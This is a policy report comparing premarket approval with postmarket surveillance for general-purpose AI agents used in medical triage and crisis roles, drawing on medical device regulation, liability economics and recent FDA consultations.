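# Approving high-risk AI agents in advance or monitoring them in use, with evidence from medical devices

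## What the two regimes are and why triage and crisis uses test them

A general-purpose AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that can answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject. Businesses, hospitals and charities deploy these agents for their own users, and some end up in medical roles that nobody designed them for. There are two broad ways to control such uses. Under approval, someone reviews a use before it goes live and can refuse it. Under surveillance, someone collects evidence about a use after it goes live and acts on the findings. Medical device law has combined the two for decades, so devices supply much of the evidence on how well each works.

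Suppose a small clinic puts a general chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours, parking and insurance. A woman types that her father's speech has been slurred since lunch, and asks whether the clinic can see him tomorrow. The chatbot offers her a nine o'clock appointment. Slurred speech can mean a stroke, and a nurse would have told her to call an ambulance. Other visitors start asking outright whether they need the emergency department, and the chatbot answers them too. The clinic never asked for this use, the company that built the model never tested for it, and no regulator knows the chatbot exists.

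That company is the AI provider because it develops a model and offers it to others. In this report, "provider" never means a doctor or hospital. The clinic is the deployer because it put the agent to work for its own users. Repurposing means using an agent in a role that its provider did not declare or test. It can happen without anyone deciding on it, as it did in this clinic.

The chatbot is doing triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should go. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, so that someone stays at home with a stroke. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent, so that someone spends the night in an emergency department with a pulled muscle and takes up a doctor's time. A system can usually make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of its safety. In a crisis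 role, the chatbot instead responds to a person at risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and the wording of its reply may matter as much as the judgement behind it.

Something close to the clinic's chatbot has already reached a large public. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined a blood-pressure app from a Hong Kong company with a chat function called "AI Doctor", which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. By June 2024 the app had an estimated five million downloads or more, and it had no approval as a device in the US or the EU. The researchers typed in three invented cases and two physicians judged the answers:

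- For chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the AI Doctor recommended rest and an appointment with a cardiologist. The physicians would have sent the person for immediate care.
- For chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, which can mean a blood clot in the lung, it suggested jet lag and prescribed light exercise.
- A user whose sister had died of a hereditary cancer wrote of not being able to take any more. The reply dealt with genetic testing and missed the distress.

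Three scripted conversations cannot establish an error rate, Freyer and colleagues chose the app as an extreme example, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The case still shows how easily one product took on both roles. The app's maker claimed a medical purpose, while the clinic claimed none for its chatbot, and that difference matters a good deal in law.

### Two gates, two gatekeepers

"Approval" can refer to either of two reviews. In provider approval, the AI provider reviews a deployer's intended use before the deployment may go live. The clinic would have had to describe the chatbot's job to the AI company and wait for permission. In regulator approval, a public authority, or a body it designates, reviews a product before it may be sold for a stated use. The clinic, or a software firm working for it, would have had to submit evidence that the chatbot triages safely.

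The two gatekeepers have different information and incentives. An AI provider has the model, can test it as much as it likes and can withdraw a deployer's access. But the deployer is its customer, and the provider's staff may know little about emergency medicine. A regulator has clinical reviewers and legal authority but not the model. In the United States, this regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its digital health advisers, the general models that many products use are not usually intended as devices. Device law therefore applies to the products built on them. The builder is responsible for its product's safety, even though it may find it hard to learn how the underlying model was trained.

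### How device law decides what needs review

Under device law, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker states or shows. FDA infers this purpose from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. So the same chatbot can be a medical device on one website and ordinary software on another. Under European Commission guidance, purpose alone likewise determines whether software is a device, wherever it runs. IMDRF lists triage among the medical purposes a device can have. Software that serves such a purpose without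 being part of a physical device is called software as a medical device (SaMD).

The clinic's chatbot may count as SaMD. FDA focuses its oversight on, among other things, software that analyses a particular patient's situation and gives that patient a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. Telling a caller to go to the emergency department looks a lot like that, even though the clinic intended the chatbot only to give its opening hours. FDA acknowledged in the same briefing that generative AI makes the limits of intended use hard to set, because a loosely controlled product can start performing new functions. Its example is an app meant to look up known interactions between herbs and drugs, which might start directing patients to a different combination.

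It is even less clear whether chatbots used in a crisis count as medical devices. A chatbot that treats a mental health condition may be a device, but US law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no link to disease. A companion app that a suicidal teenager confides in fits neither description well. Makers can also disclaim any medical purpose. The law firm Covington (2026) pointed out that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI leaves open which functions count as devices.

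Once a product counts as a device, its risk class determines the review. The US has three classes, and FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* matches each to its usual route to market. Devices in all three classes must meet general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and incident reporting. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. The European Commission describes four EU classes, from low risk (I) through IIa and IIb to high risk (III).

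| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance (US) | Most class II devices and some class I | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally on the market |
| De Novo (US) | Novel devices of low or moderate risk, with nothing on the market to compare them to | That general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
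| Premarket approval, PMA (US) | Class III, the highest risk | Scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use |
| Notified body assessment (EU) | Classes IIa, IIb and III | A quality system and technical file that satisfy a designated private body |

Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* explains that the older device must either have been on sale before 28 May 1976 or have itself been found substantially equivalent, so the comparison can run through a chain of earlier products. Under PMA, FDA judges the device on its own merits and requires clinical data. In strict US usage only PMA is "approval" and a 510(k) brings "clearance", but both count as regulator approval in this report.

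Viz.AI Contact, triage software that went through De Novo review, scans CT images of the brain for signs of a blocked large vessel and texts a specialist if it finds them. Its maker gave FDA a retrospective study of 300 images that compared the algorithm with two neuroradiologists, along with evidence that the alerts reached specialists sooner. FDA let it onto the market and created a new device classification, so later products with the same intended use can take the 510(k) route. The software was fairly easy to review because it takes one kind of input and answers one question, and a specialist still looks at the scan. A chatbot is harder to review because it accepts whatever a frightened person types. FDA expects that a generative product would often raise different safety questions from an older non-generative product with the same purpose, which would rule out a 510(k) based on the older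 product.

In the EU, the review is done by notified bodies, private organisations that national authorities vet and designate to assess devices. The maker of a device in class IIa or above needs one before it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it. According to EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, a training page from a patient-education organisation, the work usually includes an audit of the maker's quality system and, depending on the device, a review of its technical documents. Makers may choose any notified body in the EU. Software is classified under Rule 11 of the device regulation, which Lexaris reproduces. The rule puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa, but raises it to IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. On that wording, software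 that decides whether chest pain needs an ambulance could well be in class III.

All these routes examine a product at one moment, but software changes over time. The US partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA authorises together with the device and which lets the maker carry out the listed changes without a new submission. The plan helps with changes that the maker can foresee and describe, but the maker may be unable to do either for a new version of another developer's model.

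### Three kinds of surveillance

Surveillance means collecting evidence about a product in use and acting on it. Its three forms differ mainly in who has to notice a problem.

Passive incident reports, which device regulators call adverse event reports, depend on somebody noticing harm, suspecting the product and reporting it. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury to which its device may have contributed within 30 calendar days of learning of it, or within five work days if the public needs urgent protection. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals and outpatient treatment facilities have ten work days to report a death or serious injury. A physician's office has no such duty, so the clinic in the illustration might not have to report harm even if its chatbot were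 a device.

FDA receives more than two million reports a year and keeps them in a public database called MAUDE. In *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, FDA warns that reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody knows how often people use the devices.

Section 522 of the US device statute lets FDA require the makers of certain class II and class III devices to study them after they reach the market. FDA guidance says the agency can order a study when it clears or approves a device, or at any time afterwards. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* lists as one of the grounds that a failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A triage agent would probably meet that test, provided that someone had first brought it to FDA as a device.

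Conversations with a hosted agent pass through computers that the AI provider or the deployer controls. Either of them can have staff or a second program read all or a sample of the conversations and flag the dangerous ones, without waiting for a patient to complain. This live monitoring has no real counterpart for a hip implant. FDA can demand something similar from the makers of some class II devices, through a special control that requires them to track performance after launch.

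In device law, the usual way to act on evidence of a problem is a recall. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* includes both removals and corrections made where the device is in use, such as a repair or a new label. Companies start most recalls themselves, and FDA has rarely had to force one. Recall classes run in the opposite direction to device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious, with a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death, while a class I device carries the least risk. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a correction might be new instructions to the model or a block on certain topics, and that of a removal is switching the agent off.

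### Five ways an agent can fail

Triage and crisis uses put an unusual strain on both regimes. The user is a layperson, often alone, with no clinician to check the agent's answer before the user acts on it. Harm can follow within hours, and no one else may notice the agent's part in it. If a man dies at home after a chatbot told him to rest, he cannot report it, and his family may never learn what he asked. A general agent can also take on either role without modification. Triage begins when a user mentions a symptom, and a crisis conversation may begin with talk of exams or a breakup.

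The failures that matter fall into five kinds, according to where the control broke down:

1. *The agent errs on a standard case.* Someone describes a textbook problem briefly and clearly, and the answer is wrong. The AI Doctor's jet lag diagnosis belongs here.
2. *The agent errs only in long or realistic conversations.* It handles the textbook version, then goes wrong when the user leaves out the key symptom, plays it down, or has been talking to it for three hours.
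3. *The agent errs after a model update.* It behaved well until the AI provider changed the model underneath. FDA warned in 2024 that product makers may have very little control over such changes.
4. *The agent errs in a use nobody declared.* This is the clinic's chatbot.
5. *Someone or something detects the error, but nobody acts.* A filter flags the conversation or a complaint arrives, and the agent carries on as before.

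One incident can belong to several of these categories. The woman whose father was slurring his speech encountered a standard-case error in an undeclared use. If the clinic's receptionist read the log the next morning and did nothing, the incident was also a failure to act.

There is little reason to expect either regime alone to catch all five, because they are discovered at different times and by different people. A reviewer before launch can test only the current version, for the uses someone has named, with the conversations someone thought to write. FDA accepts that testing every conceivable input to a generative product is unreasonable, and notes that a slight change of phrasing can change the answer. Surveillance can examine real conversations, but only after people have had them, and only where somebody keeps the records and can recognise a bad answer. Evidence is needed to show how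 far good test design or fast monitoring can narrow these gaps. But where people already know of an error and leave the agent running, more evidence from testing or monitoring may not help much, because somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent and a reason to use that authority.

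## The case for approval before deployment

Calls to check AI products before release, rather than after, grew quickly in 2023. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, studied the FDA as a model in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and reported that both industry leaders and regulators wanted stricter standards. The argument for requiring approval in triage and crisis roles has four premises: the harm can be permanent, the maker knows more than the buyer, makers produce good evidence only when sales depend on it, and a product in wide use is hard to withdraw.

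### Why the proof should come first

A reviewer can use invented patients to discover that an agent tells people with heart attacks to rest. After launch, real patients would get that advice before anyone discovered the fault. The AI Now Institute notes that enforcement often comes long after the harm, too late to put it right. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, add that the earlier developers find a risk, the more they can do about it and the less it costs them. For the same reason, aircraft engineers run simulations before anyone boards.

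Delay can do permanent harm too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation, says in its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients. So supporters of approval have to believe that a bad agent does more damage than the lack of a good one. That is plausible when people can call a nurse instead, but less obvious at night when nobody answers.

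The second premise is that buyers know less about an agent than its maker does. A clinic that buys a triage agent sees a demonstration and a price, while the maker has the test results and the complaints of other customers. In 2025 the American Hospital Association told FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical means to manage complex AI, according to 24x7, a trade magazine on medical equipment. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) reports that MGMA, a group for medical practices, wants to see what data a model draws on and how its maker validated it. If buyers cannot tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, they will not pay more for the safe one, and its maker has little commercial reason to spend money on making it safer. A regulator can require makers to provide data that no single hospital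 could get.

The best figures for the third premise come from drugs. When FDA approves a drug, the company often promises further studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a count of such promises for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 and had submitted another eight for review. Some of the rest may only have been late, but the same companies had finished the trials required for approval. AI developers, who mostly don't need approval, have tended to test what is easy to test. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it, which is most of what matters in a crisis conversation.

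The fourth premise still applies to AI agents, even though a company can switch off a hosted agent in minutes and cannot do that with a hip implant. To force a recall after launch, a regulator has to show that the product is dangerous, whereas before launch the maker has to show that it is safe. By the time of a recall, deployers may also have cut the staff who used to answer the phones, and some users may have nobody else to talk to. If a deployer has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers, the AI provider cannot switch it off.

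### What the threat of refusal does to research

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, calls this arrangement "approval regulation". He and Carson Ezell define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. A 2023 US executive order met only half of this definition, because it required developers of some powerful models to report test results to the government but did not make release depend on the results.

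Carpenter and Ezell argue that required testing and the approval decision strengthen each other. A regulator can dictate how firms run their tests because firms need the results to enter the market. The regulator's standard is also likely to be higher than a firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments before submission rather than the decision itself.

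An invented example shows the mechanism. A company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its triage agent is safe. It expects to earn $10 million if it launches a safe agent and to lose $2 million if it launches an unsafe one, since patients bear most of the harm and few of them trace it to the agent. It could run a trial that a safe agent passes 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe agent 20 per cent of the time. The possible results are:

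- **Pass** (probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80). The chance that the agent is safe rises to 0.76 / 0.80, or 95 per cent.
- **Fail** (probability 0.20). The chance that it is safe drops to 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 per cent.

Even if the agent failed the trial, the company would expect to make 0.2 × $10 million − 0.8 × $2 million = $0.4 million by launching it. It would launch whatever the result, so the trial is worth nothing to it. If a regulator refuses any agent with less than a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the company can't sell the agent without the trial. With the trial, it can expect to make 0.76 × $10 million − 0.04 × $2 million, or about $7.5 million, so it would now pay up to that amount for the trial.

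Liability could achieve some of what approval does. If an unsafe launch cost the company $20 million instead of $2 million, it would cancel the launch after a failed trial, and the trial would be worth $2.8 million to it even without a regulator. But that depends on families and courts tracing the harm to the agent, which is difficult when nobody but the user saw the conversation. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval and liability coexist in many fields, so a government doesn't have to choose between them.

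Firms also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next product. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one has this incentive. It would also affect an AI provider or a health software firm with many planned releases, but would have little effect on a clinic with one chatbot.

The theory predicts that companies will do more research, and that it will be the kind the regulator asks for. If the regulator asks only for tests on short textbook cases, companies will pay for those, and nobody will learn what the agent does in the third hour of a conversation with someone who is suicidal.

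The history of US drug law gives the theory some support. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the federal government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but not block them before sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s after a crisis, and Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962. An advocate of approval can argue that the country tried surveillance alone and gave up on it. Carpenter and Ezell put more weight on the fact that pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials also had to mature before regulators could judge a drug in advance. On their reading, governments could require approval for AI before anyone has tests good enough to base it on.

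### Who wants a gate, and in whose hands

Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) contains one of the fullest plans for a public gate. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared class III medical devices with foundation models, the general models on which chatbots run. It judged the models at least as complex as the devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It asked for two gates:

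1. Regulators would approve the foundation model before it goes on the market, with audits by third parties.
2. In critical or high-risk areas, regulators would also approve the application built on the model. Existing agencies for each sector would decide which uses to allow, according to risk.

A triage agent would presumably meet both. The institute would place the burden of proof on the developer throughout and charge industry mandatory fees to fund regulators and outside evaluators. It also wanted monitoring after release, and a duty on developers and deployers to suspend a harmful model. It acknowledged that high compliance costs could entrench large companies and that regulators might rely too heavily on industry's expertise. It excluded the regulation of AI in medicine, so applying its argument to triage extends it beyond its original scope.

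Stephen Gilbert, who later helped to test the AI Doctor app, and his colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots built on large language models require approval as medical devices. Their argument has had little effect so far. After FDA published its discussion paper in August 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

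Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to require tests of high-risk agents before deployment, like crash tests for cars. The tests would measure agency, which they break down into how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it works without human input and how persistently it pursues a goal. They propose to measure these traits from the model's internal activity and to allow less agency in sensitive fields. They have not yet tried the method. It also would not solve much of the triage problem, because a system with little agency can still mistake a stroke for tiredness.

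Clinicians and hospitals joined the debate in October 2026, when FDA's comment period closed. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing clinicians and hospitals wanted technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association said in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* that FDA should scale its oversight to risk.

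These groups have an interest in the outcome, since responsibility that does not fall on developers may well fall on their members. They are also asking for less than premarket approval, because a developer could answer for safety by paying damages or monitoring its product without asking permission to sell it. RAPS reported a clearer split over premarket review in an earlier round of comments. ACR, a clinicians' group, said that FDA had to adapt its premarket evaluation significantly for generative AI. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the current rules were sufficient.

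The Ada Lovelace Institute and Boddy and Joseph want a public authority, rather than the AI provider, to decide whether an agent can be deployed. The Institute holds that evaluation by third parties has worked better across industries than evaluation by a company or its business partners. One argument for leaving the decision to the provider is that makers are best equipped to evaluate. But a provider's review of its own customers is a form of self-regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell report that libertarian critics of an "FDA for AI" would rely on, along with liability and duties of care.

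The third premise is also a reason not to leave approval to the AI provider. The provider loses a customer each time it refuses approval, so it has reason to base its standard on its own losses rather than on harm to patients. Concern for its reputation may lead it to set a higher standard, and how AI companies have used the approval powers they already have is a fair test of that. The premise about knowledge supports giving the provider a large part in the testing, but not the final decision.

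### An agent with no single use

A regulator that approves a drug approves a particular molecule, and one that approves a hip implant can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all have much the same implant. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a general model offers anything comparable. Deployers retrain it or wrap it in other software, and each change can alter the risk. This makes it hard to tell when a modified model has become a new product, or whether an incident with one version is relevant to another.

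Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for example, and can estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can list all the harms the most advanced AI could cause, let alone estimate their probabilities. As a warning, they cite the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. FDA had already accepted that nobody can test every input. In a passage of the August 2026 paper that RAPS quoted, the agency also doubted that testing even a representative sample would be practical.

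The usual reply is to approve each deployment rather than the model itself. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA's approach carries over most directly to the application or use case, where a reviewer can most readily check safety and effectiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce does not favour heavy review and opposes letting a risk label automatically trigger a particular route, but it also wants FDA to judge specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, and to avoid claims about general competence. FDA has suggested a similar approach, in which a model's developer could file information about the model with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and the builder of each device would still bear the burden of proof.

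This reply is strong for triage. Carpenter and Ezell worry most about catastrophic risks, which have no established indicators. The dangers of triage, by contrast, are well known, and emergency physicians could list the conditions that an agent must not miss. Crisis roles are harder because experts may disagree about what a good response looks like, but the outcomes to avoid are clear enough.

This reply puts the burden of proof on deployers. Carpenter and Ezell note that deployers have less expertise and money than the model's developer, and the clinic with the chatbot would have to prove the safety of something it cannot inspect. The Ada Lovelace Institute's first gate would help because regulators would examine the model itself, but they would again have to approve something with no single use.

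Approving the deployment also assumes that it has limits. A regulator could clear the clinic's chatbot for questions about parking, on condition that it sends anyone with a worrying symptom to emergency services, and could test whether it does. A general assistant that an AI provider offers directly to the public has no such limits, because people can use it for anything the model can do. In its letter, the Chamber asks FDA to decide function by function what counts as a device. Under that approach, the assistant could need approval for triage but not for many of its other functions. But it would have to refuse medical questions, which people already ask, until it was approved.

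## The case for monitoring after deployment

People already ask general assistants about chest pain, whether or not a regulator has approved the answers. The companies that host these assistants can read the conversations, which no reviewer has before launch. The case for monitoring rests largely on how much more these conversations can reveal than a test.

### What a test before launch misses

A study done for approval measures one version of a model on one group of test patients, and the maker has to freeze that version months before launch. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) calls this a snapshot. The results can be badly wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* cites a 2021 study that found the model's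 predictions were substantially worse than its developer had reported. An independent test before the sale might have found the same problem, so this case is at least as much a reason to distrust developers' own figures as a reason to doubt testing in advance.

FDA's doubts about testing a representative sample of inputs also support monitoring after deployment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more broadly that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that arise only when people use a system. In triage, even a complete list of the conditions to look for would not be enough, because test writers would also have to anticipate what patients ask. A man having a heart attack, for example, may ask only whether he can take a second antacid.

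The model also changes. If an AI provider updates the model behind a clinic's chatbot every few months, a study from March provides little evidence about the agent that patients use in July. Innolitics asked FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a cloud vendor's model.

Rare failures are hard to find in a small test. If an agent gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 medical conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding no dangerous answers. A service that handles 100,000 such conversations a week would produce about ten, enough for reviewers to see a pattern if they read the right conversations. Developers can simulate very large numbers of conversations, which weakens this argument, but simulation doesn't help if none of the simulated patients behaves like the real ones.

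Hosted agents are also easy to correct, which favours monitoring them in use. Mistakes at launch do less harm if the AI provider can fix them for every user at once, so a regulator can reasonably require less certainty beforehand. But a bad update can reach every user just as quickly.

### When liability works better than rules

The best-known theory of when to act before harm and when to act after it comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) he compared safety regulation with lawsuits and named four things that decide between them:

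- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether companies could pay in full for the harm they do;
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Shavell wrote about lawsuits, whereas surveillance can also lead to a recall. But the threat of a lawsuit is a large part of a company's own reason to monitor its product, so his conditions are a fair test of how much a regulator can leave until after deployment.

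His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the problem into a formula. Society wants a company to choose the spending on safety, x, that minimises

x + p(x) · h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. A company that faces only lawsuits minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, and y is what the company owns. If q is below 1, or if h is larger than y, the company spends too little.

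Suppose a triage agent has a 60 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone this year, causing $5 million of harm, and $1 million of safety work would cut the chance to 20 per cent. The work is worth doing because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. But if only three families in ten would sue, the work saves the company just $600,000 in expected damages, so the company has no financial reason to do it. If the deployer is a clinic with $2 million in assets, it won't do the work either, because it would save only $800,000 even if a suit were certain. A court could make up for the missing suits by multiplying the damages, but that has no effect on a clinic that couldn't pay more.

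In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company's product is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation still does better than liability when companies are similar, when few victims sue, or when companies have little money.

For a triage agent, the condition about knowledge favours acting afterwards, at least against an AI provider, because the provider has the model and the logs and the regulator usually has neither. Agents also vary in danger, from one that books appointments to one that answers a suicide line, and a single standard would fit few of them. Acting afterwards loses much of this advantage when an agent is repurposed. Neither the clinic with the chatbot nor the provider knows that the clinic is running a triage service. In Shavell's model, companies that underestimate a risk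 take even less care, and a better-informed regulator can correct for this.

Proving what caused the harm is harder. Shavell gave health risks as an example of harm that victims may be unable to trace. A hosted agent, unlike a leaking factory, can leave a transcript, but the company usually holds it. A widow whose husband died after a chatbot told him to rest must know that the transcript exists before her lawyer can ask for it. She must then show that he would have called an ambulance without that advice. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts can judge fault best where they can reconstruct how the person and the system interacted. Where that evidence is missing, it considers strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, the better way to compensate them. Victims would still have to prove that the system caused the harm. Some reforms described in *Unbounded Harms,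 Bounded Law* would presume an AI system defective unless its developer or deployer showed otherwise.

The largest AI providers could afford the damages for many deaths, while a small clinic, charity or start-up might go bankrupt over one. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval of the most advanced models, raises the possibility of harms so large that paying for them would ruin even the developer. Triage errors usually injure one person at a time, which makes that less likely, but a faulty update could mislead thousands of people in the same week.

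Shavell (2012) showed that liability for negligence has a cost advantage over regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while a regulator must also check companies that never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers them reasonably well suited to harms from the everyday use of AI, but estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the US vaccine injury programme. Courts also make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable verdicts can scare firms away from useful products, and that safety standards set in advance can bring firms back if compliance reduces or removes their liability. A maker of triage agents might well prefer advance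 approval if it limited liability in this way.

Liability alone is therefore poorly suited to a triage agent, and Shavell thought that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health. In his model, the best arrangement combines liability with a standard before launch, as long as lawsuits have enough force. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a suit leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If suits are too rare or companies too poor to pay damages, liability adds nothing and the standard should not be lowered. By that logic, a regulator can ask for less before launch only if something afterwards makes companies careful.

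### Who wants to move the evidence, and what they would keep

In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative product's benefits and risks before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that had proposed the same exchange at an FDA meeting in 2024, supports it. It argues that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and that monitoring would give FDA more evidence. It suggested a nightly check in which an AI model writes test cases suited to a particular site, software works out the right answers, and the system compares them with the product's outputs.

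Innolitics would still have FDA review a product before launch, but with less evidence. It also advises makers to restrict the product's inputs and outputs so that users cannot turn it into a general chatbot, and to test it with people who try to do so. The firm builds such test systems and writes FDA submissions, and its clients would save money if FDA required less evidence before launch.

Testing an agent on invented cases every night repeats a premarket test. It would catch a change in the model, but if none of the invented patients plays down his symptoms, an agent that is dangerous for patients who do will pass every night. Requiring evidence after launch instead of before also gives a company less reason to produce it, as the drug companies' unfinished studies suggest.

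The Paragon proposal, by Coleman and Pencina (2025), is narrower. Paragon is a health policy institute whose slogan begins "Reforming Government". Coleman is a research fellow there who also consults for the health care market, and Pencina is the chief data scientist of Duke Health, a hospital system. They would concentrate monitoring on devices that can cause real harm and are unpredictable, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Steady or harmless devices would stay under the ordinary rules. If a risky device's outputs shift as it takes in new data, they would repeat the maker's original tests, frequently at first and less often if the results hold. If the variability is built into the model itself, as in language models, hospitals' record systems would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline, and a registry shared by all the health systems that use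 the device would pool the totals.

Coleman and Pencina call the FDA's premarket review "still necessary" but oppose adding a second, more extensive round. Their registry would be voluntary, and they expect makers to join for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The same fear can also keep makers out, because a record of bad answers is evidence against the company that kept it.

A triage agent built on a language model would qualify for the closest monitoring, but the scheme assumes that the agent is used in a hospital. If someone types their symptoms into a phone at home, the hospital will have no record of it until they arrive, and perhaps not even then. The scheme's definition of unpredictability also excludes agents that are consistently wrong. An agent that told every heart attack patient to rest would be predictable, so it would get only premarket review and ordinary incident reports.

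The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents both sellers and buyers, since its members include device makers, AI model providers and health systems. In its October 2026 letter, the Chamber asks for less than Innolitics does. It wants task-by-task testing before launch to establish where a product is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. It then wants FDA's requirements to depend on the product's safeguards, test results and controls after launch. These requirements should not jump suddenly between categories, because makers could design around the jumps.

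The Chamber also asks FDA not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it directly. It wants FDA to consider instead whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care, and how urgent the matter is. Dropping the presumption is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for next month's appointment. By the Chamber's criteria, however, a triage chatbot would rank near the top for risk, because nobody reviews its answer and the user may have only an hour to act.

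It is less clear how much monitoring the industry would accept in return for lighter review. When FDA asked in an earlier consultation how to track AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. Medical groups thought reporting was the manufacturers' job. The companies that opposed new requirements may not be the ones that want lighter review, but a regulator that relaxed its review standard before securing more monitoring could end up without either safeguard.

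### Does someone have to be hurt first?

The main objection to monitoring after deployment is that it reveals a danger only after people have been hurt. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites legal scholars, among them Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who favour regulation in advance because it can prevent harm that a lawsuit can only compensate. The number of people hurt before the danger is noticed depends on how easily injuries can be traced to the agent. If one injury in 20 leads to a report that names the agent, it takes 20 injuries, on average, to produce the first report, however small the launch.

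Shadow operation avoids this. The agent handles real cases, and staff record its outputs without using them. FDA's paper lists shadow operation among the ways to confirm a product's performance, and the Chamber wants examples of when it would produce good enough evidence. On a hospital telephone line, a nurse could take each call as usual while the agent silently rated its urgency, and the hospital could compare the agent's ratings with the nurse's decisions. No caller would act on the agent's mistakes. But the nurse would be asking the questions, so the trial would not show whether the agent would have asked about slurred speech. This problem is worse in crisis conversations, because each reply affects what the person writes next. After the first exchange, the agent would be judging a conversation that might have gone differently if the agent had been replying.

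A small launch still exposes real users, and it helps mainly when a company is slow to act. Suppose a fault injures one user in 10,000 and the company needs two weeks to fix it after the first report. In that time, the fault would injure another 140 people if the product had 100,000 users a day, but only one or two if it had 1,000. But a small launch takes much longer to reveal faults. At 1,000 users a day, the twentieth injury would come after about 200 days, so a company learns very little from one quiet month.

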